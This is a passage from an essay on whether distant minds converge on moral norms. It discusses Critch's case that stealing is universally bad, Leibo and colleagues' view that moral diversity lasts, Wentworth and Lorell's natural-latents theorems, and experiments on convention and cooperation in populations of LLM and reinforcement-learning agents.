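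In response, Critch asked how often Dai intervened. He argued that if Dai took over after more than half of the small pieces of text an agent produced, it would be odd to call it a separate agent, and the boundary should go around the whole system. Another commenter argued that today's coding agents have no established claim to their resources, so taking those resources back upsets no expectations and isn't stealing as Critch defines it.

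Both replies save the definition but concede much of Dai's point. The norm would be true inside the centrally directed civilization, but it would have a use only where that civilization meets another. Critch had already allowed for civilizations whose parts have no plans of their own, but he treated them as edge cases. Whether they are edge cases depends on how many there are and how much each one counts. One commenter suggested that if the weights reflected resources, Critch was giving too little weight to both bacteria and civilizations under unified control that had consumed their home planet.

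Critch proposes choosing the weights by starting with any broad distribution over minds, asking which distribution each of those minds would consider broad, averaging the answers, and repeating. He thinks an even-handed starting point will more likely than not yield "stealing is bad" at every stage. A commenter worried that the procedure would instead favour agents who think that only they exist. Suppose, for example, that there are two kinds of mind, each with a starting weight of one half. Open minds give both kinds equal weight, while closed minds give weight only to closed minds. Each round of averaging then halves the open minds' weight, first to 1/4, then to 1/8, and so on towards zero.

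Critch answered that civilizations grow better when their members recognize that others exist and do useful things. This is a reason to expect few closed minds among successful civilizations, but it doesn't fix the averaging procedure, which in the example gives nearly all the weight to closed minds even when they start as a tiny minority.

### Minds that ask other questions

Dai also suspected that Critch had chosen stealing because it is a prominent moral question for humans, and suggested that norms may depend so much on context that other civilizations would never try to coordinate on a norm about stealing. Critch replied that he had arrived at stealing while working on a mathematical description of agents as parts of their environment. He noticed that wherever agents persist, there are tendencies to respect the boundaries around them, almost by definition. He then looked for ordinary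 words for the ways of crossing a boundary, and "stealing" was the word for taking something out of someone else's boundary.

Critch replied that he doesn't need others to ask the question. The shared attempt to agree is part of the thought experiment, and he doesn't claim that real civilizations are making it. This answers the charge that his argument relies on a hidden false assumption, but it also limits what his conclusion can explain. If no two civilizations ever try to match their moral verdicts, it makes no difference to what either does that both would have said "bad". The conclusion becomes useful when two parties do meet, know little about each other, and need a starting point.

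An answer that seems obvious to one population may not seem obvious to another. A commenter who had lived mostly in Paris thought first of meeting in the square in front of Notre-Dame. The commenter then asked Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 the same question, and it chose the Eiffel Tower in English and the square in French. Critch welcomed the example, because his definition always refers to a particular population. But the example also illustrates the main risk in his method, which is that people who try to imagine the whole cosmos may rely on the part they know.

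### How much content the norm retains

Critch's definition of stealing refers to expectations about control, which differ between communities. In the fishing village where each family has its own stretch of the bay, a family that drops its nets off a neighbour's beach is stealing. In the village with the closed season, where people fish wherever they like, the same family does nothing wrong. Fishing off one's own beach during the spawning months is an offence only in the second village. The two villages can therefore agree that stealing is bad without agreeing that any particular act is stealing.

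This is deliberate. Critch says that his argument doesn't presuppose any particular property system, and that even people who hold everything in common need some stable expectations about access. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms*, a post that applies his earlier mathematical work on boundaries, notes that the definition in that work also leaves open what form boundaries take. According to the post, this makes the definition general but leaves it unclear how to apply it in the real world.

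So the norm against stealing, "don't upset established expectations about who controls what", is close in form to the driving rule, "keep to the side that others keep to". Both require people to respect a local convention without specifying what it is. Critch anticipates the complaint that he has built the conclusion into the definition, and partly accepts it. He says the starting argument has to be nearly self-evident, or distant minds could not count on one another to see it. He finds it more interesting how recognition builds on itself afterwards.

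The norm still has some content, because it rules out a population in which nobody can rely on keeping anything. An observer who arrives in a third village knowing nothing of its customs can expect that some things there belong to someone or are subject to some rule of access. She can also expect people to object when someone takes things unexpectedly, though she cannot predict who owns the bay.

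She also can't predict that the ownership will be fair. Critch doesn't count predation or parasitism as stealing where they are stable and expected, because he wants a norm that as many civilizations as possible could accept. But suppose a village has handed most of its catch to a stronger neighbour every autumn for generations. Everyone expects this, so the neighbour may not be stealing, and a family that hides its fish could seem to be the one violating expectations. Critch would condemn the original threat, since he thinks it is bad for one civilization to seize another's resources by force, but his norm may still protect the arrangement once it has become a custom.

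### The case for lasting diversity

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue against assuming moral convergence. They object to what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational agents with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on one correct set of beliefs, values or plans. They compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate, which geometers can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They suspect that the rest of AI safety and ethics can likewise do without the axiom.

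Their main argument is that people can't tell which of their own norms all cultures share. Children absorb "thin" moral principles common to all cultures along with "thick" ethical systems peculiar to their own, and breaking either kind of rule brings the same punishment. A family in the village that burns a net every spring is fined for refusing, just as it would be for overfishing, so the fine doesn't show the family that only one of the rules protects the fish. Leibo and colleagues also cite research on traditional skills, which finds that people rely on inherited techniques without understanding why they work. They reason that if foragers can't see which steps in preparing food are essential, citizens of a complex society are unlikely to see which norms are essential.

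Leibo and colleagues add that disagreement lasts. Some cultures think a fair division is an equal one, while others divide according to need, effort or rank, and these ideas lead to different economic arrangements. Some people value blunt speech as honest and others find it offensive. The researchers argue that practical devices such as traffic laws, property systems, courts and parliaments hold diverse societies together. People may comply because they accept a court's authority, because they fear the police, because they profit from the arrangement, or out of habit. A society can function while many of its members only act as if they agreed with its rules.

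Leibo and colleagues take their picture of moral progress from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared it to sewing together a large, many-coloured quilt rather than to seeing something true more clearly. In the version they posted on a discussion forum, they add that any attempt to identify and impose a single vision risks becoming coercive, because it treats people who don't fit the chosen model as irrational.

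Critch's conclusion is less vulnerable to this than it appears. He argues that the cosmic answer itself favours letting populations keep their own values, and he doesn't predict that discussion will produce a single ethics. Leibo and colleagues accept that some thin principles are universal, so they could accept "stealing is bad" as one, provided each community decides what counts as stealing.

The two sides do disagree about Critch's third step. He thinks that beings who reflect will easily notice which norms have a short, general argument behind them. Leibo and colleagues think that people reasoning in their own culture's vocabulary can't tell general norms from local ones, so the fact that a norm feels obvious is no evidence that it is general. Critch's defence is that he is asking what any civilization would need to function, not what imagined aliens would like. Asking this does screen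 out some local customs. The net-burners, for example, could work out that a civilization without nets has no reason to share their rule. But they might have much more trouble with a rule whose purpose they misunderstand, or one so familiar that they can't imagine a society without it.

Leibo and colleagues decline to assume convergence on any kind of question, even factual ones, because they consider standards of evidence to be cultural norms. They allow that better information can settle some disagreements, but they still overstate their case. Anyone who accepts Ana and Ben's payoffs and can do arithmetic will agree on how patient the two must be for permanent retaliation to sustain cooperation. Villagers who can't recognize a pointless rule from the inside can also learn that it is pointless by visiting a village without it, or by dropping it for a few years and counting the fish.

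### What would count against each side

Critch says he would probably have to change his verdict if someone found a simpler and more widely recognizable argument *for* stealing that worked at many scales. Examples of thieves who prosper would not be enough, because a practice that benefits one party while harming the larger system fails at the next scale up. He also wouldn't regard widespread theft as a refutation, since he never claimed that people follow the norm. But he does predict, in the first step of his argument, that most civilizations, weighted by population, have some norm against stealing. A universe dominated by large, long-lived civilizations without such a norm would undermine that step.

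Leibo and colleagues say that whether norms converge is an empirical question. It would count against their view if deep moral disagreements disappeared as people gained education, information, time to think and freedom from domination. They say the record so far shows the opposite. But they also present their starting point as a choice of axiom, which evidence can make less useful but cannot refute. Their empirical claim is easier to test, though real societies have never come close to the ideal conditions that the opposing view requires.

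An experiment could test the point on which the two sides disagree. Critch cites a 2013 study by Krupka and Weber that used coordination games to find out what people consider appropriate. A larger version could recruit people from societies with very different property rules and pay them for matching the most common answer worldwide. The questions would cover both taking what others expect to control and each society's strictest taboos. If Critch is right, participants should agree about the taking and realize that outsiders won't share their taboos. If people can't distinguish general norms from local ones, they should expect the world to share both. Because all the participants would be human, agreement would be weak evidence about alien minds, but a failure to agree would be strong evidence against a norm that every civilization is supposed to recognize.

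## Which level a natural latent can describe

Critch asks which moral verdicts distant minds would settle on if they were trying to agree. Wentworth and Lorell start with a more basic question: if two minds have studied the same part of the world separately, when can we be sure that one mind's concepts translate into the other's? Two theories can predict exactly the same events with entirely different concepts, a problem the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. In practice, concepts seem to match more often than this suggests. *Natural Latents* points out that babies can learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down what it could mean before they heard it.

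*Natural Latents* proves that certain conditions guarantee a match. Whether cooperation or a particular norm meets those conditions depends on which observations one compares.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose two observers, Alice and Bob, study the same two things, X₁ and X₂. These could be two portions of a gas, or the traffic in a harbour in two different weeks. Each observer explains them with a latent variable (written Λ), something they infer rather than observe, such as the temperature of the gas.

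Λ *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent for anyone who knows Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

For example, if a die has an unknown bias, earlier rolls help to predict later ones, but only because they are evidence about the bias. Earlier rolls don't improve the predictions of someone who already knows the bias.

Λ is *redundant* if an observer could work it out from either observation alone, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In a photograph of a bicycle, the bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches because any one patch shows it.

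A natural latent both mediates and is redundant. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is a natural latent over portions of the gas that are some distance apart. It is redundant because each portion has the same temperature, and it mediates because, once we know the temperature, we can learn nothing about the details of one portion from the details of another.

Real cases meet these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Someone who is 90 percent sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question has 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The redundancy error is the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only X₁ or only X₂. The mediation error is how much information X₁ and X₂ still carry about each other for someone who knows Λ.

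### Why one observer's latent fixes the other's

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Alice's latent is the side on which boats pass each other in a channel, and she can tell the side from either of two weeks of traffic. Bob has another latent, and the two weeks are independent given its value. If some value of Bob's latent didn't determine the side, then under that value boats would sometimes pass on the left in the first week and sometimes pass on the right in the second. Because the weeks are independent given that value, both would sometimes happen together. But boats always pass on the same side in both weeks, so every value of Bob's latent must determine the side, whatever else the latent includes.

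When the conditions hold only approximately, the mediator may leave some uncertainty about the redundant variable, but no more than the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. *Natural Latents* illustrates this with Carol, who flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then does the same again. She starts out considering every bias equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so the mediation error is zero. The more common side is nearly redundant, because the batches almost always agree about it unless the bias is very close to one half. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the more common side in the first. Knowing the bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the more common side.

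The more common side doesn't determine the bias, because a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time and one that lands heads 90 percent of the time will both give mostly heads. So although the more common side is redundant, it doesn't mediate.

The result about translation follows:

Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if her latent is also redundant, and therefore natural.

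The "if" half restates the central theorem. For the "only if" half, Wentworth and Lorell observe that X₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂, since anyone who knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about it from X₂. Bob could therefore use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent. If Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to work it out from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is what redundancy means.

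The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Bob's latent may contain much that Alice's lacks, such as each week's weather. But if both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂ and already make the same predictions about them. Even then, a natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only when some quantity always takes the same value in both observations and accounts for everything they have in common.

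*Natural Latents* doesn't discuss norms. The three cases that follow are illustrations, with invented numbers, of how its conditions would apply to them.

### One society, observed twice

A visitor to a fishing village knows that boats have a rule for passing each other in the channel, but not whether they keep left or right. She considers the two equally likely. Each time two boats meet, they follow the rule with probability 0.9, independently of what other boats do. She watches three encounters in spring and three in autumn.

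All three encounters in a batch go the same way 73 percent of the time. She is then 99.9 percent sure of the rule, with about 0.015 bits of uncertainty left. Otherwise they split two to one, which leaves her 90 percent sure, with 0.469 bits left. On average, one batch leaves

0.73 × 0.015 + 0.27 × 0.469 ≈ 0.14 bits.

The two batches are independent given the rule, so the mediation error is zero. Any mediator another observer uses therefore leaves at most about 0.28 bits of uncertainty about the rule. Longer batches lower this bound quickly. With nine encounters in each, one batch leaves about 0.005 bits of uncertainty and the bound falls to 0.01 bits. *Natural Latents* recommends grouping observations for a similar reason. Splitting 1,000 rolls of a biased die into two batches of 500 gives a much better bound than treating each roll as a separate observation.

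Here the natural latent is the particular norm. The more abstract fact that the village has *some* rule for passing doesn't qualify, because it doesn't make the batches independent. A visitor who knew only that fact could still use the spring encounters to predict the autumn ones. Natural latents tend to be specific in this way because they must include everything the observations have in common.

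How the village enforces its rule is harder to recover. Suppose the visitor knows the rule and thinks the village is equally likely to punish breaches with a fine or with exclusion from the market. She would learn which from a single breach, but a batch of three encounters contains no breach 73 percent of the time, so on average it leaves 0.73 bits of uncertainty about the punishment. Each batch would need about 30 encounters to reduce this to 0.04 bits. In a village where nobody ever broke the rule, she could learn the rule by watching but not the punishment, however many other villages she had seen punish with fines.

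### Societies with no connection

Suppose the spring encounters come from one village and the autumn encounters from another, and each village chose left or right by its own coin toss. The visitor learns nothing about the second village by watching the first, so she still has a full bit of uncertainty about the second village's rule. She could combine the two rules into one variable, such as "left in the first village, right in the second", which would mediate. But it wouldn't be redundant, because three encounters in one village leave about 1.14 bits of uncertainty about the pair. Each village's rule is therefore a natural latent within that village but not across the two.

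Features that both villages are certain to share don't help either. If the visitor already knows that every village has a rule for passing, this fact is a constant. It passes both tests, since she can work it out from anything and the two villages are independent anyway. But it carries no information, so the guarantee that Bob's latent determines it is trivially true.

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, a newer account of how to choose latent variables, treats constants in the same way. Abram Demski explains in his review *Condensation* (2025) that something common to all the variables counts as a latent only if it varies, and is otherwise background knowledge. For example, the bias of a coin is a latent only for someone who doesn't know it.

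Universal features can still be latents for someone who doesn't know they are universal. If the visitor thinks it equally likely that all fishing villages punish overfishing or that none do, the first village she visits will tell her about all the others. If she instead thinks some unknown proportion of villages punish it, that proportion plays the role of the coin's bias, and she could estimate it from either of two large groups of villages. In both cases, the natural latent describes a regularity about villages in general. Once she has learned it, it becomes part of her background knowledge and no longer explains any similarity between one village and the next.

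Real societies are rarely as separate as these two. Suppose people from the first village founded the second, and the second has kept the founders' rule with probability 0.9. Someone who learns the second village's rule then has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the first's. Common ancestry can make a particular norm approximately redundant across societies, even though neither society arrived at it independently.

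### Societies that share an environment

Two villages with no common history may still share an environment. Suppose that in some regions the fish stay near the coast, so the same families meet every season and can sustain restraint. In other regions the fish move around and the families follow them, so they seldom meet again and can't sustain restraint. The visitor doesn't know which kind of region she is in and considers both equally likely. If the region permits cooperation, each village cooperates with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and if it doesn't, no village cooperates.

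If the first village she visits cooperates, which happens 40 percent of the time, she knows that the environment permits it. If the village doesn't cooperate, there is still a one in six chance that the environment would have permitted it, which leaves her with 0.65 bits of uncertainty. On average, one village leaves

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.65 ≈ 0.39 bits.

The environment's permissiveness is only an approximate natural latent across villages, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium in a permissive environment. A village that defects there looks the same as one where cooperation was impossible. If permissive environments always led to cooperation, observing one village would reveal whether the environment was permissive, and the latent would be exact. Multiple equilibria therefore appear in this theory as a failure of redundancy. This failure also weakens the guarantee for translation,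 because an error of 0.39 bits gives a bound that allows another observer's mediator to leave open up to 0.78 of the original 1 bit.

The visitor can do better by comparing groups of villages. If she sees three villages and even one cooperates, she knows the environment permits cooperation. The table shows the average remaining uncertainty in bits.

| Chance that a village cooperates if the environment permits it | After seeing one village | After seeing three villages |
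|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

With enough villages, the environment's permissiveness becomes a good approximate natural latent even when cooperation is unlikely in any one of them. This works only if the villages reach their equilibria separately. If they all copied the first village to settle in the region, the visitor would learn no more from three villages than from one.

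The latent here is quite abstract. Like the cooperative equilibrium set, it describes what the villages could sustain rather than what any of them does.

The level at which a natural latent describes cooperation therefore depends on which societies are observed. Repeated observations of one society reveal its particular norms, and observations of several societies in the same circumstances reveal what those circumstances make possible. Observations of societies that share neither history nor circumstances may reveal nothing the observer didn't already know.

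### Selection has to do the rest

Even in the best case, the theorem is about observers' concepts, not the societies they observe. Alice and Bob could agree perfectly that two villages have opposite rules. Showing that societies come to resemble one another requires an argument about how they change, such as the earlier one that a small cluster of cooperators can spread among defectors. In the third case, such an argument would be a reason to raise the probability of cooperation from 0.8 towards 1. The theory of natural latents takes that probability as given.

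The theorem doesn't show that minds will form natural latents, so convergence among observers also needs an argument from selection. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner separated two claims that discussions of Wentworth's work often treat as one: that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, and that redundant information is a good mathematical description of those abstractions. They noted that no theorem yet showed that selection produces shared abstractions.

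Wentworth treats selection as a separate question. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he pointed out that a system can behave optimally while encrypting its inputs and decrypting its outputs, which would make its internal states look like noise. Good performance alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a mind uses recognizable concepts. He expected the structure that makes concepts recognizable to come from selection for strategies that still work when the data or the system's own parameters change slightly.

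*Natural Latents* adds two informal reasons to expect convergence. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains it, so a system that can pass along only limited information should tend to represent it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a system that can't safely rely on any one input should tend to track it. Both reasons are plausible, and both apply to the fishing village. A sailor with a poor memory will remember that boats keep left, not the details of every boat she has met, and one careless captain won't change her mind. But these are expectations about minds that already face particular pressures, and Wentworth and Lorell don't derive them from a theorem.

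The evidence from neural networks was mixed when Chan, Lang and Jenner surveyed it. Networks trained to recognize images often develop similar internal circuits. But Chughtai, Chan and Nanda found in 2023 that networks learning a mathematical task developed different representations, in different orders, even with the same architecture and data order.

### Objections to the theory

The most serious objection for norms is that natural latents depend on how one divides up the world. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles whose positions are always both positive or both negative, so each position gives some information about the other. But physicists can also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then the shared information disappears.

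The same thing can happen with the fishers Ana and Ben. Suppose that in some seasons both hold back and earn 3 each, and in others both overfish and earn 1 each. Either fisher's earnings are enough to tell whether they are cooperating, so cooperation is a natural latent over the two earnings. An accountant might instead record the total, which is 6 or 2, and the difference, which is always 0. These records contain the same information, but the difference alone is not enough to tell whether the fishers are cooperating, so cooperation is no longer redundant across the two numbers.

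Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred way of dividing things up, because causes act locally. A variable that mixes the states of five distant places makes no sense, for example. This is a good answer to strange variables, and it favours Ana's and Ben's separate earnings over the accountant's columns. But it doesn't settle whether to compare two seasons in one village or two villages in one season. Both divisions respect locality, and as the three cases show, they lead to different latents.

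A second objection is that the theorems don't account for the work of extracting information. Some functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and modern cryptography relies on them. If Bob's latent were a scrambled version of Alice's, it would completely determine hers, as the theorem requires, but Bob might never be able to tell her which side the boats keep to. Wentworth agreed that this gap exists. When he and Lorell published their theorems two years later, they still claimed only that translation was possible in principle, and said that agents would have to do the hard work of learning which words refer to which latents.

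Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the earlier theorems described infinite limits, while useful abstractions are local. For example, the speed of a rotating gear matters to someone standing beside it but not to someone in another galaxy. The 2025 theorems largely meet this objection because they apply to two particular observations and state the size of the error. Wentworth had already allowed for local abstractions in the AXRP interview. When the host imagined a house with an antenna that beams *The Simpsons* in one direction, Wentworth answered that the episode would be a natural abstraction only within the cone of air that carries the signal. A village's passing rule is also local, so any claim that it is a natural latent should specify where it applies.

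Another gap is that the mathematics in *Natural Abstractions* defines the redundant information as a whole, without dividing it into separate concepts. Two weeks in the same village might share a passing rule, a dialect and the price of cod. A natural latent over the two weeks would combine all of these in a single variable, which is not what people usually mean by a norm.

Condensation goes further here. Demski's *Condensation* explains it with an information desk where clerks answer visitors' questions from notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer, and a clerk has to fetch every notebook with a relevant tag. The aim is to give clerks as little as possible to carry. If two questions depend on the same facts, it helps to put those facts in their own notebook, so that a clerk who gets both questions doesn't carry the facts twice. Eisenstat proved that any two near-ideal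 arrangements approximately correspond to each other. *Elementary condensation* (2026) sums up the theory as the claim that there is a right answer to which concepts are in the data.

If the questions were about many villages along a coast, a good arrangement might have a notebook for each village's own rules, one for what the villages in each region share, and one for what all the villages share. The tags would record the level of each concept, and several levels could coexist. This suits the problem of cooperation better than a single latent does, because nobody has to choose in advance between particular norms and general conditions.

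The theory is young, and Demski lists several limits. Some data have no ideal arrangement, not even an approximate one. The theory counts what the clerks have to carry but ignores how hard they have to think. Demski also finds it artificial that clerks must fetch everything with a relevant tag, though the results depend on this. The theorem only compares arrangements for the same set of questions, so someone who wants to know how villages preserve fish and someone who wants to know how they honour their dead might organize what they learn quite differently without either being wrong.

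### Whether cooperation is a natural abstraction

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that there are many other ways to do what niceness, kindness and compassion did for our ancestors. A mind under similar pressures might therefore arrive at one of those instead.

Wentworth partly agrees. He claims that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions. People care about things like trees and windows, not fluctuations in quantum fields, and he thinks many kinds of mind would have concepts for trees and windows. He is agnostic about whether human values themselves are a natural abstraction, and says the main argument against it is that values differ widely between cultures. His intuition is that niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions than "human values" are, though he isn't very confident. He also accepts that the human versions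 of niceness and cooperation may be specific to an environment made up mostly of human minds.

The boat and fish examples suggest why cooperation might be a better candidate for a natural latent than "human values". Players in the same situation can sustain the same arrangements, whoever they are, whereas "human values" include many particular norms, and different societies have settled on different ones. But this supports cooperation only in the narrowest sense, because niceness as humans know it also includes feelings and habits that the payoffs don't require.

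A commenter replied to Wentworth that "human values are a natural abstraction" could mean either that alien civilizations would tend to form the concept by themselves, or that anyone who studied humans would end up with a concept of what humans value. The commenter thought human values were like the exact shape of a human body. Most civilizations would have the concept of a sphere, but hardly any would think of the human shape by themselves. All those that dealt with humans, however, would soon need a mental shorthand for it. Even then, a student of humans might find several reasonable ways to summarize what they value, because people's minds are messy and no two people want quite the same things.

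Learning about niceness by studying humans resembles the first of the three cases, in which all the observations come from one society. A visitor from another civilization could learn what humans mean by niceness, just as a visitor to the village can learn which side the boats keep to without having that rule at home. For the concept to arise independently, separate civilizations would need to share something that leads to it, as villages can share an environment. Wentworth thinks it is an empirical question which value-laden concepts are natural abstractions, and in which environments.

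## What populations of artificial agents converge on

Researchers can run the same artificial society many times to see whether it settles on the same customs, which an ethnographer can't do with a real village. They can also keep the runs in which cooperation collapsed, not just those in which it lasted. Most recent experiments use language models, programs that learn from enormous collections of human writing to continue text. Others use reinforcement learners, which start out knowing nothing and learn by trial and error to earn more reward.

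### Which convention a population settles on

The most thorough of these experiments concerns an arbitrary norm, like which side of the road to drive on. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of one language model play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't, so the game tests coordination rather than restraint. Each agent remembers only its last five meetings and isn't told that it belongs to a larger group.

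Ashery and colleagues tested three Llama models from Meta and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic, with 20 to 40 runs for each. Populations of each model came to agree on a single letter, and all but those of the oldest model did so quickly. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

If the letters were interchangeable, each of the ten should have won about a tenth of the runs. Some won far more often, and which ones did differed from model to model. Agents' individual preferences explain part of this. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, most picked A at their first opportunity, and the population always settled on A. But with the list of ten, which left out A, agents from two of the models had no detectable individual preference before their first meeting, and their populations still settled on some letters more often than others.

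To find the cause, Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with no memory chose M 50.8 percent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. After one meeting, agents nearly always kept a letter that had matched and dropped one that hadn't, whichever letter it was. An asymmetry appeared after two failures in a row. Agents that had played M and then Q returned to M in 85 percent of cases, while those that had played Q and then M returned to Q in only 45 percent. Over many meetings, this made M the usual winner. Ashery and colleagues call the effect collective bias, and testing individual agents' first choices would not have revealed it.

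They also measured how stable a convention is by adding agents that always used the other letter. Experiments with people had suggested that about 25 percent of a group must be committed to a new convention before everyone switches. Among the language models, the necessary share ranged from 2 percent (one agent in 48) to 67 percent (16 in 24). The favoured letter was harder to displace than the other, and Llama 3.1 populations that started by agreeing on Q drifted to M without any committed agents. The payoffs are the same for both letters, so this difference in stability must come from the agents.

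All the populations therefore followed the same abstract rule, which was to use whatever letter the others use. Runs of the same model also tended to agree on the letter, but forty runs of Llama 3.1 all come from the same training. The variation between models is better evidence about unrelated minds, and it suggests that they would not share the letter.

Norms more complicated than a letter can also emerge this way. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes agents that pursue their own goals while obeying any rules they infer from one another's behaviour. Even when the population started with no rules, the agents converged on shared ones without punishment. However, the designers built in the willingness to obey, so the result helps explain how a group learns its norms but not why a selfish member would follow them.

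### Learning to punish

An earlier paper, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), examined how agents learn to punish. It trained populations of 12 reinforcement learners to forage for berries. Each agent had its own randomly initialised neural network, whose only input was the pixels around the agent. Berries were worth 4 points each, but one colour was poisonous. 100 time steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, other berries became worth only 1 point to that agent. By then the agent had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had caused the loss.

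Agents could also fire a beam that took 20 points from the shooter and 35 from the target. In some populations the poisonous berry was taboo. An agent that ate it appeared to the others in a different colour, and any agent that shot the offender gained 15 points instead of losing 20. A third set of populations had this taboo and another on a harmless berry.

Without a taboo, agents never learned to avoid the poison. Agents did learn to avoid it in both sets of 15 populations with taboos, and after the early stages of training these populations earned more in total, even though punishment destroyed points. The populations with the pointless second taboo did best for part of the training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found a significant advantage in the fourth, fifth and sixth, although the sixth is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

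Their explanation is that a pointless rule gives agents practice at punishing. Chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever berry the offender ate, and with two forbidden berries there are more offenders to practise on. Once agents punish quickly, they learn sooner to avoid both berries. Among populations with only the useful taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training tended to spend less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). With both taboos, the correlation was −0.39, which could be due to chance.

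Fines can preserve a useless rule, as in the net-burning village, but in Köster and colleagues' experiment such a rule temporarily improved enforcement. This makes efficiency harder to judge, because abolishing the taboo on harmless berries halfway through training could have slowed the group's progress.

The experiment is good evidence that agents with no human data can learn to enforce and obey rules when enforcement is rewarded. It can't show that they would agree on which rules to enforce, because the experimenters chose the taboos. The experimenters also rewarded agents for punishing, which removes the problem of second-order free riders.

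Another result from the same research programme bears more directly on the content of norms. In a post about the berry study, Köster and colleagues mention an experiment in which reinforcement learners had to keep a river clean. The learners took turns cleaning it, although they could have divided it into territories, and human players of the same game had done the same. The learners had never read about taking turns, so this is some evidence that unrelated minds can converge on a specific arrangement. However, both groups faced the same river, and its layout may have made taking turns easier than guarding territory. Changing the layout would test this.

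### Cooperation among language models

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied whether cooperation would build up over generations. Twelve copies of a model played a game in which one member of each pair could give up some of its resources, and the other received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, so they could reward generosity only through reputation. The giver saw what its partner had last given, what that partner's own partner had given before, and so on for up to three steps. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. New agents then read the survivors' strategies before writing their own, and the process continued for ten generations. They ran the experiment five times with each model.

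With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average wealth rose over the generations. With GPT-4o it fell slightly in all five runs, and with Gemini 1.5 Flash it sometimes rose and then crashed. Claude produced cooperative communities in three of its five runs, although Vallinder and Hughes say it did so "reliably". In those three runs, the first generation gave away 50, 53 and 54 percent of its resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation cannot take off below some threshold. That would fit the earlier calculation that a cluster of cooperators must be large enough to spread, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

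A second version of the game added a means of enforcement by letting agents pay to destroy twice as much of a partner's wealth as they spent. Claude agents used it in only 0.06 percent of meetings and ended up somewhat richer than without it. Gemini agents used it in 14 percent and ended up much poorer.

It is also unclear how much of the change came from selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. A model with such a habit would drift in one direction even if survival were random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that Vallinder and Hughes could not rule this out, and adds a condition without selection to its own experiment. It also withholds the market's rules from the agents so that they do not plan for selection.

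*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Ana and Ben's. Each tournament began with two copies each of ten scripted strategies, a Gemini model and an OpenAI model. Higher-scoring players became more numerous over five phases. The experimenters told the models to maximize their score and gave them the probability that a match would end after each round. The table shows how often the more advanced pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, cooperated. The second column converts the chance of ending into a discount factor.

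| Chance that the match ends after each round | δ | Gemini cooperates | OpenAI cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's behaviour fits the threshold of δ = 0.5 for full cooperation with these payoffs. The OpenAI model cooperated most where the incentive to cooperate was weakest, and it had disappeared from that tournament by the third phase. By the end, 16 of the 24 players were Gemini and the other eight used a version of tit-for-tat that defects first. The two models behaved similarly when matches were expected to be long, so those matches alone would not have shown how much their strategies differed.

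In a final tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku played one another alongside two scripted strategies, and all three cooperated in more than 90 percent of moves. Payne and Alloui-Cros think that Gemini became more cooperative because it recognized partners capable of reciprocity. A simpler possible explanation is that one of the scripted strategies, which moved at random, had died out by the fourth phase, leaving fewer unprovoked defections to respond to. Each tournament ran only once, so luck may also partly explain the rise and fall of particular players.

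### Models that reason and models that contribute

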